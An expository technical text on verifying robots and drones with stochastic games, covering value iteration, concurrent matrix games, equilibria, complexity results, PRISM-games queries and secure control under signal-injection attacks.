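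The same happens in any turn-based game with finitely many states, unless there is a region where the drone can stay without risk. Without such a region, the opponent can force a violation from any state with some minimum probability within a fixed number of steps. Because this chance keeps recurring, a violation happens sooner or later. If there is a risk-free region, the value of the unbounded rule is at least the probability with which the drone can guarantee reaching it before any violation. The value can be higher, because the rule also holds if the drone stays outside the region for ever without a violation.

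The checker can also return 0 because of how the model limits distance. Suppose the drone could back off two units per round. Against an approaching vehicle, the distance would then grow by 1 with probability 0.9 and shrink by 1 with probability 0.1. On an open plain with no upper limit on d, a drone that starts at distance 2 would avoid collision forever with probability 1 − (1/9)², about 0.988. But the model counts every distance above 4 as 4, so four rounds in a row of shrinking distance are always enough to cause a collision. Such a run will happen eventually, so the checker returns 0 for B, which is correct for the model but far from the true probability on the plain.

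For most engineering purposes, the natural horizon is the length of the mission. A guarantee of 0.999 per mission gives a probability of only about 0.37 that a thousand missions will pass without a violation.

A horizon can lead to risky moves in the last steps. Under B with one step left, a drone at distance 3 can't collide whatever it does, so moving closer has the same value as backing off. A tool may return either move, and moving closer can leave the drone right in front of the vehicle when the mission ends. Checking a few more steps than the mission needs avoids this.

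The reward operators of rPATL can also express the expected number of steps before the first violation. From d = 2, the drone can guarantee an average of 11 steps until the first violation of A and 20 until the first violation of B. From d = 4, the average for B is 40. These averages can still be used to distinguish a good drone from a bad one, while the unbounded probabilities cannot.

### When to stop the updates

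With a horizon of ten steps, the checker performs ten updates and is done. Without a horizon it has to decide when to stop.

For a safety rule, the probability V_k of surviving k steps never rises as k grows. Surviving forever is harder than surviving k steps, so each V_k is an upper bound on the unbounded value, and a checker that stops early makes the system look safer than it is. Parker gives the recursion for the opposite kind of query, reaching a goal, where the values start at 0 outside the goal and rise, so stopping early gives a probability that is too low.

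A small change between updates does not show that the values are close to the true ones, because they may be converging slowly. Suppose the checker stops once an update changes no value by more than 0.00001. Take the drone under A with a failure rate of one in a million, starting at distance 1, where the first step already carries risk. The first update lowers the value from 1 to 0.999999, a change well below the threshold, so the checker stops and reports near-certain safety. The true value is 0, but it would take almost 700,000 updates for the computed value to fall even to one half.

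The remedy is to compute a lower bound at the same time and stop when the two bounds are close together. Parker mentions this approach, called interval iteration, among the improvements to solving turn-based games. In the example, the lower bound starts at 0 and stays there, while the upper bound is 0.999999 after one update. The gap is nearly 1, so the bounds rule out almost no values and the checker continues. If the user stops it early, the bounds still give an interval that contains the true probability.

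The lower bound can get stuck. Suppose the drone had a landing pad where it could sit safely forever. The pad's true value is 1, but its update only copies its previous value, so a bound that starts at 0 stays at 0 and the gap never closes. The checker can prevent this by first finding the states from which the drone can stay safe with certainty and setting their values to 1.

Loops under the vehicle's control cause a similar problem. Suppose the vehicle can move back and forth between two states and can attack from either. Both states' lower bounds can then stay at 0 indefinitely, because each is copied from the other. But the vehicle can violate the rule only by leaving the loop, so the checker must detect the loop and raise both bounds to the lowest bound among the ways out.

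### How hard turn-based games are

Each update visits every transition of the model once, so a horizon of k steps takes k passes over the model. In theory, the difficult case is an unbounded horizon, where the number of updates can be enormous. Theorists usually study this case as a yes-or-no question, such as whether the value is at least 0.95. They ask whether an algorithm can answer it in polynomial time, which means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

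Both players have optimal strategies that are deterministic and memoryless. There are finitely many of these, but with three actions in each of 100 states, there are 3¹⁰⁰, or roughly 5 × 10⁴⁷, to try. Checking one strategy for the drone takes only polynomial time, because fixing it leaves a Markov decision process in which only the vehicle has choices. Deciding whether the drone can stay safe with at least a given probability is therefore in NP ∩ co-NP, since a good strategy for the drone is a short proof that it can, and a good strategy for the vehicle is a short proof that it can't.

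Whether it also has a polynomial-time algorithm was an open question for decades. In November 2026, Asadi and Chatterjee still described this as a major open problem in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, but the question was settled by the end of that month.

The values are a fixed point of an update, meaning a table of numbers that the update leaves unchanged. If two tables differ by at most some amount in every entry, they still differ by at most that amount after the update. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, October 2026) gives a method for finding approximate fixed points of any map with this property. To solve a game exactly, the paper uses a slightly discounted version of the update, which has only one fixed point, and computes that point accurately enough to recover the true values.

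Their algorithm keeps a box that is certain to contain the fixed point. In each round, it decides for every coordinate which of two opposite faces it can safely move inwards, and shrinks every side of the box to seven eighths of its length. The hard part is deciding which face to move. To do this, the algorithm solves smaller problems with half as many coordinates, which give only weak hints, and combines many of these hints by majority vote. The running time is quasipolynomial, slightly worse than polynomial. Soleymani and Farina pointed out that a polynomial-time method for the same fixed-point problem would settle the complexity of these games.

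*A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) contains such a method. It finds a point that the map changes by at most 2^(−q), in time polynomial in q and the number of coordinates. Its core is a search procedure adapted from an OpenAI manuscript of November 24 on linear programming. The paper's main theorem instead gives an algorithm whose number of operations doesn't depend on how large or precise the numbers in the game are. That algorithm runs in polynomial time only if the number of chance states is fixed. In a blog post of November 28, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026), the mathematician Gil Kalai listed a polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic games of this kind among the month's major results.

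Value iteration is still useful. In the analysis by Lu and colleagues, the bound on the number of search queries grows with the sixtieth power of the number of coordinates, which is a factor of 10⁶⁰ for a game with ten states. The algorithm shows that no exponential barrier exists, and faster versions may follow, but a model checker can't use it in its current form.

Value iteration, by contrast, has a bad worst case, because the number of updates can grow exponentially with the length of the input when the relevant probabilities are tiny. But Parker reports that it is effective and scales well on practical models. The usual obstacle for an engineer is the number of states.

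### A robot among pedestrians

The vehicle in the drone example may do anything at every step, which would be a harsh assumption about a person walking to the other end of a pavement. *Model Checking For Safe Navigation Among Humans* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2018) uses a turn-based game in which the human mostly follows probabilities learned from data, and an opponent decides only what the data don't determine.

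They started from an existing model of how people walk along a virtual sidewalk with three tasks: following the path, avoiding obstacles and picking up litter. Earlier researchers had obtained it with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from people's behaviour what they are trying to achieve. For each task the model has a table of scores for turning left, going straight on and turning right. The scores depend on the distance and angle to the nearest relevant object. Junges and colleagues turned these scores into a game on a grid:

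1. For each task, find the nearest object and look up the three scores.
2. Add up the scores, weighted by how much each task matters to the person.
3. Convert the totals into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes a move with score q likely in proportion to e^(q/τ).

The temperature τ controls how predictable the person is. At τ = 0.1, a move that scores 0.1 higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely. At a very high τ, the person moves almost at random.

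In the first step, the model doesn't determine which obstacle the person reacts to if two are equally near. Junges and colleagues let the robot's opponent choose between them, while the learned probabilities determine where the person goes. A strategy for the robot therefore has to work however these ties are resolved, but it may rely on the learned probabilities everywhere else.

The robot can turn by 90 degrees or move forward. Like the drone, it moves first in each round, so it can't base its move on the person's next one. It counts as safe if it never occupies the same cell as the person. In one version of the game, the person ignores the robot. In another, the person avoids it as they would a fixed obstacle.

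Even small grids produced large games, partly because the state also records which objects are still there:

| Grid | Obstacles / litter / waypoints | States in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 1 / 1 / 2 | 2.5 million |
| 8 × 8 | 2 / 2 / 3 | 16 million |
| 11 × 11 | 2 / 2 / 3 | 74 million |
| 11 × 11 | 4 / 4 / 4 | 2.7 billion |
| 16 × 16 | 2 / 2 / 7 | 3.1 billion |

The researchers used PRISM-games, which offered two ways of storing a model. In compressed, symbolic form, every one of these games was built within 30 seconds, but solving took 270 to 4,800 seconds on the 8 × 8 grids and 70 hours on the smaller 11 × 11 game. With an explicit list of states, solving was faster, but building took up to 20 hours on the 8 × 8 grids and up to 200 hours on the smaller 11 × 11 game. Only the explicit version could output a strategy, so they obtained no strategies for the two largest games.

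Learned data made the problem worse. Handwritten models tend to repeat a few probabilities, and tools compress this repetition well, but the learned tables contained a great many different probabilities. The model files were up to 100,000 lines long, compared with up to 1,000 for typical examples.

The safety probabilities in the study come from a simplified model without the opponent. When objects tie, the person always reacts to the one closest to straight ahead, or to the left one if they are still tied. This turns the game into a Markov decision process. Junges and colleagues asked how likely the robot was to cross an 8 × 8 grid without a crash. One strategy achieved 92% within 10 steps and 93% within 30, while a more patient strategy achieved 90% and 99%.

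Neither strategy is best for both deadlines, so the choice between them depends on how much an early arrival matters. The figures also combine two kinds of failure, because a run violates ¬collision U≤k goal if the drone either crashes before reaching the goal or arrives late. The remaining 8% for the first strategy could be crashes, late arrivals or a mixture. The percentages assume a fixed convention for resolving ties, so they are not guaranteed to hold for every way of resolving them. The study gives no comparable figures for the full game.

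Junges and colleagues also used model checking to examine the learned pedestrian without a robot, and found some odd behaviour. On a 20 × 20 grid, most walks took more than 30 steps to reach the other side, because the model rewarded visits to waypoints and did not penalise going round in circles. The modelled person often left the grid, since the score tables contained no information about its edges. The way ties were resolved considerably affected whether the person arrived in time, at least at low temperatures. The researchers thought some of the modelled behaviour quite likely contradicts earlier experimental observations of real people. The computation doesn't show whether a robot that is 99% safe among these walkers would be more or less safe on a real pavement.

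## Two robots that move at the same time

The vehicle in the drone example always saw the drone's move before it made its own. Two robots that meet head-on in a corridor choose at the same moment, and neither sees the other's choice. Suppose each has to take the left or the right side of the corridor, as seen from one end. If they take different sides, they pass safely. If they take the same side, they collide with probability 0.8 and stop in time with probability 0.2. Robot 1's probability of avoiding a collision is therefore:

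| | Robot 2 goes left | Robot 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 goes left | 0.2 | 1 |
| Robot 1 goes right | 1 | 0.2 |

What robot 1 can guarantee against a hostile robot 2 depends on who sees what:

- If robot 2 sees robot 1's move before choosing, it copies the move, and robot 1 can guarantee only 0.2.
- If robot 1 sees robot 2's move first, it takes the free side and is safe with probability 1.
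- If both choose at once, robot 1 can toss a fair coin. The sides then match with probability 0.5 whatever robot 2 does, so robot 1 is safe with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6.

When both robots choose at once, robot 1 can't guarantee more than 0.6, because robot 2 can toss a coin too. Robot 1 also needs its own coin toss, since always choosing "left" guarantees only 0.2 because robot 2 might also go left. The toss doesn't help if robot 2 sees the result before choosing.

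A turn-based model has to put the two moves in some order, so it would give 0.2 or 1 for this corridor, both far from 0.6.

### Solving a matrix game

Game theorists call such a table a matrix game. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and the entry is what the row player wants to be high and the column player wants to be low. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, solve these games by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints. Let z_ij be the entry in row i and column j, and x_i the probability with which the row player picks row i. The program is:

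- maximize v
- subject to x_1·z_1j + x_2·z_2j + … ≥ v for every column j
- where the x_i are at least 0 and add up to 1

Each constraint covers one possible move of the opponent, so v is guaranteed against all of them. The solution gives the value of the game and the probabilities that achieve it. The corresponding program for the column player minimizes v and has the same optimal value, as John von Neumann proved in 1928.

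The best probabilities are often uneven. Suppose the left side of the corridor is wider, so two robots there collide with probability only 0.4. Let robot 1 go left with probability p. If robot 2 goes left, robot 1 is safe with probability 0.6p + (1 − p) = 1 − 0.4p. If robot 2 goes right, this probability is p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.8p. The smaller of the two is highest where they are equal, at p = 2/3, which guarantees robot 1 a 0.733 probability of staying safe, compared with 0.6 if it chose a side by flipping a fair coin.

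### One matrix game in every state

A concurrent stochastic game has a table like this in every state, except that a move usually leads to another state instead of ending the game. Value iteration handles this by filling the table with the values from the previous round of updates:

V_(k+1)(s) = value of the matrix game with entries z_ij = Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, i, j) · V_k(s′)

P(s′ | s, i, j) is the probability of moving from s to s′ when the players choose i and j. The starting values are the same as in the turn-based case. The only change is that the checker solves a small linear program instead of taking a maximum over minimums.

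If the robots have to pass each other in three corridors in a row, each update multiplies the value by 0.6, so robot 1 can guarantee a value of 0.6³ = 0.216. In a turn-based model, the value would be 0.2³ = 0.008 if robot 1 always moved first, and would still be 1 if it always moved second.

The drone does no better by moving at the same time as the vehicle than by moving first. Under formula A, from distance 2 and over ten steps, it could guarantee 0.387 when it moved first and 0.736 when it moved second. Solving the matrix games for simultaneous moves gives exactly 0.387. At distance 1, approaching is the vehicle's best move whatever the drone does, so the drone gains nothing by hiding its choice. At distance 2, the drone's best move is to keep its place, which works equally well against either of the vehicle's moves. The drone can guarantee 0.736 only by seeing the vehicle's move and cancelling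 it.

A strategy for a concurrent game generally assigns probabilities to actions, whereas a player in a turn-based game never needs to randomise. If the game has a finite horizon, the strategy needs a separate set of probabilities for each state and each number of steps left.

### What an imposed order changes

A model that makes one player move first in every round may underestimate what that player can guarantee, but never overestimates it. The reverse holds if the player moves second. An engineer with a turn-based tool can therefore get a cautious answer by letting the robot under test move first, though the answer may be too cautious to be useful, as in the corridor example.

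Kwiatkowska and colleagues measured the effect of simultaneous decisions in a model of two investors and a stock market. The investors choose when to invest, the market can bar them from investing in some months, and both earn less if they cash in during the same month. The researchers calculated how much the first investor can expect to earn over three months if the second investor and the market both work against it. In the turn-based version, its best strategy is to invest at once, for an expected profit of 3.75. With simultaneous decisions, it can guarantee an expected profit of about 4.33 by investing in the first month with probability of about 0.49 and otherwise waiting, because the second investor can no longer be sure of picking the same month.

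With a single investor, they found no gain from simultaneous moves. The market has the same information as the investor and can work out the best time to invest without seeing the investor's decision, much as the vehicle can at distance 1.

Making agents take turns in a model can also hide an attack, so the system looks safer than it is. One example models service providers who share information about which users pay. In the older turn-based version, a user had to finish one transaction before starting another. In the concurrent version, the user can approach several providers at once and get more services without paying, because the providers have no time to warn each other.

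### Two robots on a grid

The robot benchmark in the same study is a larger version of the corridor. Two robots start in diagonally opposite corners of a square grid, and each tries to reach the corner where the other started. At each step, a robot picks a diagonal, horizontal or vertical move towards its goal. The model represents obstacles only as a 0.25 probability that a robot goes in a direction next to the one it picked. For example, a robot that aims north-west goes north with probability 0.125 and west with probability 0.125.

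On a 3 × 3 grid, suppose the robot in the south-west corner tries to go north while the robot in the north-east corner tries to go south-west. They crash if the northbound robot slips to the north-east, into the centre, and the other robot moves as intended. The probability of this is 0.125 × 0.75, or about 0.09.

The proposition "crash" is true when both robots are in the same cell, so swapping neighbouring cells in one step doesn't count as a crash, although real robots would collide. This affects the results, because two robots that follow the diagonal without slipping meet in the central cell if the grid has an odd number of cells per side, but pass through each other if the number is even.

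The main query is

⟨⟨rbt1⟩⟩ Pmax=? [ ¬crash U≤k goal1 ]

which asks for the highest probability that robot 1 can guarantee of reaching its goal within k steps without a crash before then. Kwiatkowska and colleagues set the deadline k equal to the side of the grid and recorded these sizes and times:

| Side of the grid, and deadline | States | Transitions | Preliminary graph analysis | Value iteration |
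|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 226 | 6,610 | 0.02 s | 0.04 s |
| 8 | 3,970 | 201,650 | 0.27 s | 1.1 s |
| 12 | 20,450 | 1,221,074 | 1.6 s | 5.7 s |
| 16 | 65,026 | 4,198,450 | 5.9 s | 35 s |
| 24 | 330,626 | 23,049,650 | 47 s | 185 s |

Building the largest model took another 63 seconds, so the whole check took about five minutes. The number of states grows with roughly the fourth power of the grid's side length, because there is about one state for each pair of positions. With a third robot, it would grow with roughly the sixth power, reaching close to 200 million states on the largest grid.

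The number of choices matters as much as the number of states, because most of the checking time goes to solving matrix games. Each robot has at most three moves, which keeps these games small. In another benchmark, a protocol for sharing a radio channel, the tool handled more than three million states, but in most of them no player had a real choice. When players have choices in almost every state, Kwiatkowska and colleagues put the limit at hundreds of thousands of states for a two-hour run.

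Without a deadline, robot 1 can guarantee a safe arrival with probability 0.912 on a grid of side 5, 0.939 on side 10 and 0.958 on side 20. Robot 1 has more room to avoid the other robot on a larger grid. These probabilities look high against a hostile opponent, largely because robot 2 may only move towards its own goal, so it can't wait in ambush, turn back or give chase. The guarantee covers every move allowed to robot 2 in the model, but a real saboteur would have more options.

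### When each robot has its own goal

Two delivery robots from the same company have no reason to attack each other. Each wants to arrive, and treating the other as an enemy leads to needlessly cautious plans. An equilibrium query gives each robot a goal of its own:

⟨⟨rbt1:rbt2⟩⟩ max=? ( P[ ¬crash U≤k goal1 ] + P[ ¬crash U≤k goal2 ] )

The colon separates the two sides. The checker looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither robot can raise its own probability of success by changing only its own strategy. If there are several, the checker picks one with the highest sum of the two probabilities, which is called a social-welfare Nash equilibrium. It also requires the pair to be an equilibrium from every state of the game, including states the robots reach only by accident.

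If both robots in the corridor with two equal sides want to avoid a collision, there are three equilibria. In two of them, the robots take opposite sides and each is safe with probability 1. In the third, both toss a coin to choose a side, and each is safe with probability 0.6. The social-welfare criterion rules out the third equilibrium.

An equilibrium gives robot 1 its stated probability only as long as robot 2 follows its equilibrium strategy. Robot 2 has no reason to deviate if the model describes its goal correctly, but it might do so because of a fault, an attack or a goal that the modeller got wrong. By definition, robot 2 gains nothing by deviating, but there is no limit on the harm to robot 1. Suppose robot 1 always goes left. If robot 2 also goes left, robot 1 is safe with probability 0.2, well below the 0.6 that a coin toss would have guaranteed.

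Both robots must also follow the same equilibrium. If one robot's team computes "robot 1 left, robot 2 right" and the other robot's team computes the reverse, the robots take the same side even though each follows an optimal plan.

An engineer can measure this exposure by fixing robot 1's equilibrium strategy and computing the minimum probability of safety over everything robot 2 could do.

In the grid benchmark, cooperation helps the robots a great deal. Without a deadline, and on grids of side 4 or more, Kwiatkowska and colleagues found an equilibrium in which each robot arrives safely with probability 1. He and Parker (2026) reran the benchmark in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* as a baseline for games with uncertain probabilities. With tight deadlines of 4, 8 and 12 steps on grids of side 4, 8 and 12, the two robots' probabilities of arriving safely add up to 1.55,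 0.92 and 0.49 respectively, compared with 2 when there is no deadline.

These deadlines leave one spare step. Crossing a grid of side 12 without using that step takes eleven diagonal moves in a row with no slip, which has a probability of only 0.75¹¹, about 0.04. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from robots arriving late rather than crashing.

The sums also give an upper bound on the probability that one robot could guarantee against a hostile partner. In an equilibrium, each robot gets at least its guaranteed probability, since it would otherwise switch to the strategy that guarantees more. The two robots are in mirror-image positions, so their guaranteed probabilities are equal and can't exceed half the sum. The bounds for the three grids are 0.78, 0.46 and 0.25.

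A high sum can be split unequally. On grids with an odd side and little time to spare, Kwiatkowska and colleagues found that one robot takes the diagonal and the other a longer route. If both took the diagonal, they would probably crash, so one gains by going round, but if both went round, one would gain by returning to the diagonal. PRISM-games can instead look for an equilibrium that makes the two robots' results as equal as possible. It also supports correlated equilibria, in which the players follow a shared random signal that none of them gains by ignoring. In the corridor, a traffic light that assigns the sides at random would be such a signal.

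The algorithm for equilibria works through the states like value iteration, but each state has two tables, one for each robot's probability. Once one robot's result is settled, for example because it has arrived, the algorithm assumes that this robot helps the other from then on. Neither helping nor getting in the way would change the settled robot's own result, so a designer who relies on the computed probability has to program it to help.

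Finding the best equilibrium is also slow, because the tool looks for all of them. In a test game with 12 actions per player, Kwiatkowska and colleagues found 523,251 equilibria, which took almost two hours for one pair of tables. The robots have only three moves each, but the equilibrium query on the largest grid took about 29 minutes, compared with just under four minutes for the hostile version.

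### Rules that hold in every equilibrium

A regulator might not be able to choose which equilibrium the robots settle into, so rational verification checks whether an LTL formula holds in some equilibrium or in all of them. Gutierrez, Hammond and colleagues (2021) extended this to concurrent stochastic games in *Rational Verification for Probabilistic Systems*. Each player has an LTL formula as its goal and cares only whether the goal holds with probability 1. E-Nash is the problem of deciding whether a given formula holds with probability 1 in at least one equilibrium, and A-Nash is the problem of deciding whether it holds with probability 1 in every equilibrium.

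In their example, a sender and a receiver transmit a file in n blocks. A block can go through only if both are active at the same step, and the network loses each block with some probability. After any step in which no block goes through, they start again from the beginning. Both want the file to arrive eventually. If both are active with positive probability at every stage, the file arrives with probability 1, and this is an equilibrium. Staying idle for ever is also an equilibrium, because neither can transmit anything alone. For "the file eventually arrives", the answer to E-Nash is therefore yes and the answer to A-Nash is no.

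The corridor has the same problem. Suppose each robot's goal is to avoid a collision with probability 1. If both robots toss a coin, they are in equilibrium, because neither can guarantee avoiding a collision while the other moves at random, but they collide with probability 0.4. A-Nash is the more relevant test for a safety rule, and the corridor fails it.

Gutierrez and colleagues proved that both problems are complete for doubly exponential time, which makes them as hard in the worst case as checking LTL formulas on a Markov decision process. Their results cover only probabilities of 1 and probabilities above 0, not whether a rule holds with probability 0.95 in every equilibrium.

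Questions about exact numbers are much harder. One such question is whether a game has an equilibrium in which each player's expected payoff lies in a given range. If the payoff is 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, a player's expected payoff is the probability of reaching the goal. Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026), in *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games*, point out that no algorithm can answer this question in general, even for games with ten players that end with probability 1 however they play.

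The paper's own algorithm solves an approximate version of the problem in exponential time. It must answer correctly only if a suitable equilibrium exists or if nothing close to one does. A game that is certain to end has almost certainly ended after some computable number of steps, so the algorithm can let strategies ignore the earlier history from then on. For each combination of strategies, it tracks only each player's expected payoff and the most that player could get by deviating.

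PRISM-games avoids the undecidable problem of finding an equilibrium with prescribed payoffs. For these queries, it divides the players into two sides and computes one equilibrium with the best sum of the two sides' payoffs.

### Formulas the tool accepts

For concurrent games, PRISM-games accepts X, F and U inside the P operator, and F and U may have a step limit. G is available through negation. Each pair of square brackets can hold only one temporal operator. Reward queries can cover the total over k steps, the reward at step k or the total until some event. PRISM-games supports long-run averages and combinations of several objectives only for turn-based games.

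A query can contain another query. For example, with a reward of 1 per step, ⟨⟨rbt1⟩⟩ Pmax=? [ F ⟨⟨rbt2⟩⟩ R≥10 [ F goal2 ] ] gives the highest probability with which robot 1 can make the game reach a state where robot 2 can make its average number of remaining steps to goal2 at least ten. The inner query starts afresh in each state with new strategies for everyone, so unlike nested temporal operators in LTL, it can't express a rule about what happens later in the same run.

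For equilibrium queries without a step limit, Kwiatkowska and colleagues also require that, for a goal of the form p U q, the game reaches a state where q holds or p fails with probability 1, whatever the players do. "Reach the goal without crashing" meets this condition in the benchmark because each robot keeps moving towards its corner. "Never crash" meets it only if a crash is certain, which would make the query pointless. A user who wants an equilibrium between robots that only need to avoid each other therefore has to set a step limit.

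To check a more complex rule, the user adds the monitor to the model. Suppose the rule is G (near → X ¬near), which means that the robots may come near each other but not stay near for two steps in a row. In the PRISM-games 3.0 paper, Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe the features this needs. A model consists of modules, each with its own variables and commands. A module that makes no choices doesn't have to belong to a player, and its commands can depend on the actions of all the players and on the new values of other variables. Their example is a radio channel whose state depends on which users transmit.

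The monitor can be a module of this kind with one variable m, which is 0 if the robots are apart, 1 if they have just come near each other and 2 for "bad". A command for the case where both robots go left could be written like this:

`[left1,left2] m<2 -> (m' = near' ? m+1 : 0);`

After the step, m goes up by one if the robots are now near each other and returns to 0 if they aren't. Once m is 2, no command applies, so m stays at 2. The module needs such a command for each combination of actions, and the initial value of m must match the starting positions. The query `<<rbt1>> Pmin=? [ F<=20 m=2 ]` then gives the lowest probability that robot 1 can ensure for breaking the rule within 20 steps.

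The prime after "near", which is easy to forget, refers to the value after the current step. Without it, the monitor would lag one step behind and miss a violation at step 20. The monitor at most triples the number of states.

### Playing without a deadline

With a horizon of k steps, solving k rounds of matrix games gives the exact value, apart from rounding errors. Without a horizon, concurrent games behave in ways that turn-based games don't, as a small constructed game shows. A courier robot tries to get through a gate while a guard robot tries to keep it out. At each step, the courier runs or waits, and the guard simultaneously closes the gate or leaves it open. If the gate closes while the courier is waiting, it springs back and stays open permanently.

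| | Guard closes the gate | Guard leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Courier runs | caught | gets through |
| Courier waits | gets through | same situation at the next step |

Let V_k be the highest probability of getting through that the courier can guarantee with k steps left. Solving the matrix game gives V_(k+1) = 1/(2 − V_k). Starting from V_0 = 0, the next values are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and in general V_k = k/(k + 1), so the value without a deadline is 1.

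But no strategy guarantees that the courier gets through with probability 1. If it runs with probability 0.01 at each step, a guard that closes the gate catches it with probability at most 0.01, and a guard that never closes the gate eventually lets it through. The courier therefore gets through with probability at least 0.99. Running with probability 0.001 raises this guarantee to 0.999, and smaller probabilities bring it still closer to 1. A courier that never runs has no guarantee of getting through, because the guard can leave the gate open forever.

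Asadi and Chatterjee recall the general result that the player who wants to avoid a set of states always has an optimal strategy that depends only on the current state. The player who wants to reach the set may have only near-optimal strategies of this kind, which can come as close to the value as desired. This helps with safety rules, because a robot that has to avoid "bad" can play optimally by storing one set of probabilities for each state of the product game.

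In some games, however, near-optimal memoryless strategies of either player need probabilities that are doubly exponentially small in the size of the game, of the order of 2^(−2^n). For n = 10 this is 2^(−1,024), or about 10^(−308), and no robot could reliably carry out an action with such a probability. Writing the number in full also takes exponentially many digits. A horizon can keep the probabilities larger. With 20 steps left, for example, the courier's best probability of running is 1/21.

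Stopping value iteration when the values barely change is as unreliable in concurrent games as in turn-based ones. After 999 updates in the gate example, the computed value is 0.999 and the next update changes it by less than one millionth, but the true value is 1. PRISM-games used this kind of test for concurrent games in 2020, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues warned that it gives no bound on the error. They suggested extending the methods that compute lower and upper bounds for turn-based games to concurrent games. They also cited a proof that a useful approximation can take exponentially many updates in the worst case.

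### How hard concurrent games are

If the transition probabilities are fractions, the value of a turn-based game is also a fraction, but the value of a concurrent game may be irrational. Suppose an operator permanently recalls the courier with probability 0.5 whenever both robots wait. The value V then satisfies V = 1/(2 − V/2), which gives 2 − √2, about 0.586. With many states, values can depend on each other through long chains of such equations, and comparing a value with a threshold like 0.95 may require extremely high precision.

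Asadi and Chatterjee therefore treat computing the value to within a given error separately from deciding whether it is at least a given threshold. Their results are for reaching a target, but also apply to avoiding one.

The obvious method for the approximation is to guess a near-optimal strategy and check it. Strategies with doubly exponentially small probabilities are too long to write out, so earlier researchers stored them in a compact form, like floating-point numbers. Checking such a strategy was still hard because it had to be compared with all the opponent's deterministic replies. The best earlier bound therefore assumed a helper that can answer any question in the class NP in one step. Asadi and Chatterjee removed the need for this helper by showing that the approximation problem is in TFNP, the class of search problems that always have a solution and for which a computer can check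 a proposed solution in polynomial time.

They proved that both a "yes" and a "no" answer to the threshold problem can be expressed as the statement that some system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Previously this was known only for "no" answers. They also strengthened the evidence that the problem is hard by showing that it is at least as hard as deciding whether a short sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications produces a positive number. Repeated squaring quickly produces numbers with exponentially many digits, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for deciding whether the result is positive.

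The approximation problem might be easier. It's known to be at least as hard as solving turn-based games, but those now have a polynomial-time algorithm, so this is no longer evidence of difficulty. But the fixed-point method behind that algorithm doesn't carry over directly. The standard way to approximate a concurrent game is to discount the future very slightly, and the discount factor may have to be doubly exponentially close to 1. Locating the fixed point accurately enough could then take exponentially many digits, and the method's running time grows with the number of digits.

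## A patrolling robot under attack

The hostile robot in the corridor was a separate machine, but an attacker can also interfere with a robot's own controls. In *Secure Control Under Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, Niu and Clark model an attacker who injects false data into the control signal. The robot carries out the sum of the controller's input, the attacker's input and a random disturbance. If the controller sets a speed of 1 metre per second and the attacker adds −0.4, the robot moves at roughly 0.6 metres per second. The controller and the attacker are the two players of a concurrent stochastic game.

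The robot in their example must satisfy the rule G F goal ∧ G ¬unsafe. The first part requires that at every step the robot is at the goal or will reach it later, so it has to keep returning to the goal forever. The second part is an ordinary safety rule that the robot must never be in an unsafe state. Niu and Clark (2020), in *Optimal Secure Control with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, extended the method to arbitrary LTL formulas. Their main example is an unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV) that must patrol three places in order, forever, without hitting an obstacle.

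### Who commits first and who sees what

In this Stackelberg game, the controller commits to a strategy, and the attacker observes it before choosing an attack. The strategy assigns probabilities to the controller's actions, and an attacker can learn these probabilities by watching the robot for long enough. The two players choose at the same time at each step, so the attacker knows the probabilities but not which action the controller has just drawn.

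In a game like the corridor, the controller loses nothing by committing first, because a coin toss still guarantees 0.6 as long as its result stays secret. But secrecy is a strong assumption when the attacker tampers with control signals. An attacker who intercepts and rewrites each command sees it before acting, so the game becomes turn-based and the guarantee in the corridor drops to 0.2. The simultaneous model suits an attacker who can add to the signal without reading it. Niu, Fu and Clark, in *Optimal Minimum Violation Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems under Attacks*, weaken the attacker further by giving it only a limited view of the controller's strategy.

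### Why a monitor is not enough

A monitor for bad prefixes can check G ¬obstacle, but the patrol rule, like the landing rule without a deadline, has no bad prefixes. No finite flight can fulfil the patrol rule either, whereas a landing fulfils the landing rule, because the UAV could stop patrolling after any number of rounds. A checker that used only the monitor would therefore accept a UAV that never leaves its landing pad.

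A deadline for each round would turn the patrol into a safety property, but a single late round would then break the rule permanently. If each round has even a small, fixed risk of being late, a late round is certain to occur over an infinite run.

The words "in order" are also easy to formalise wrongly. The formula G F (place1 ∧ F (place2 ∧ F place3)) does not impose an order, because it is equivalent to G F place1 ∧ G F place2 ∧ G F place3. A UAV that flies 3, 2, 1, 3, 2, 1, … forever satisfies it, since after every visit to place 1 the UAV later reaches place 2 and then, later still, place 3. Excluding the reverse order requires additional safety rules such as G (place1 → (¬place3 W place2)), which keeps the UAV away from place 3 after a visit to place 1 until it has been to place 2.

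### Automata for infinite runs

To handle recurring tasks, the checker needs an automaton that judges a run by which automaton states occur infinitely often. Five states are enough for a patrol that ignores visits out of turn:

| Automaton state | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Elsewhere | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| next: 1 | next: 2 | next: 1 | next: 1 | next: 1 | bad |
| next: 2 | next: 2 | next: 3 | next: 2 | next: 2 | bad |
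| next: 3 | next: 3 | next: 3 | round done | next: 3 | bad |
| round done | next: 2 | next: 1 | next: 1 | next: 1 | bad |
| bad | bad | bad | bad | bad | bad |

The automaton accepts a run if "round done" occurs infinitely often.

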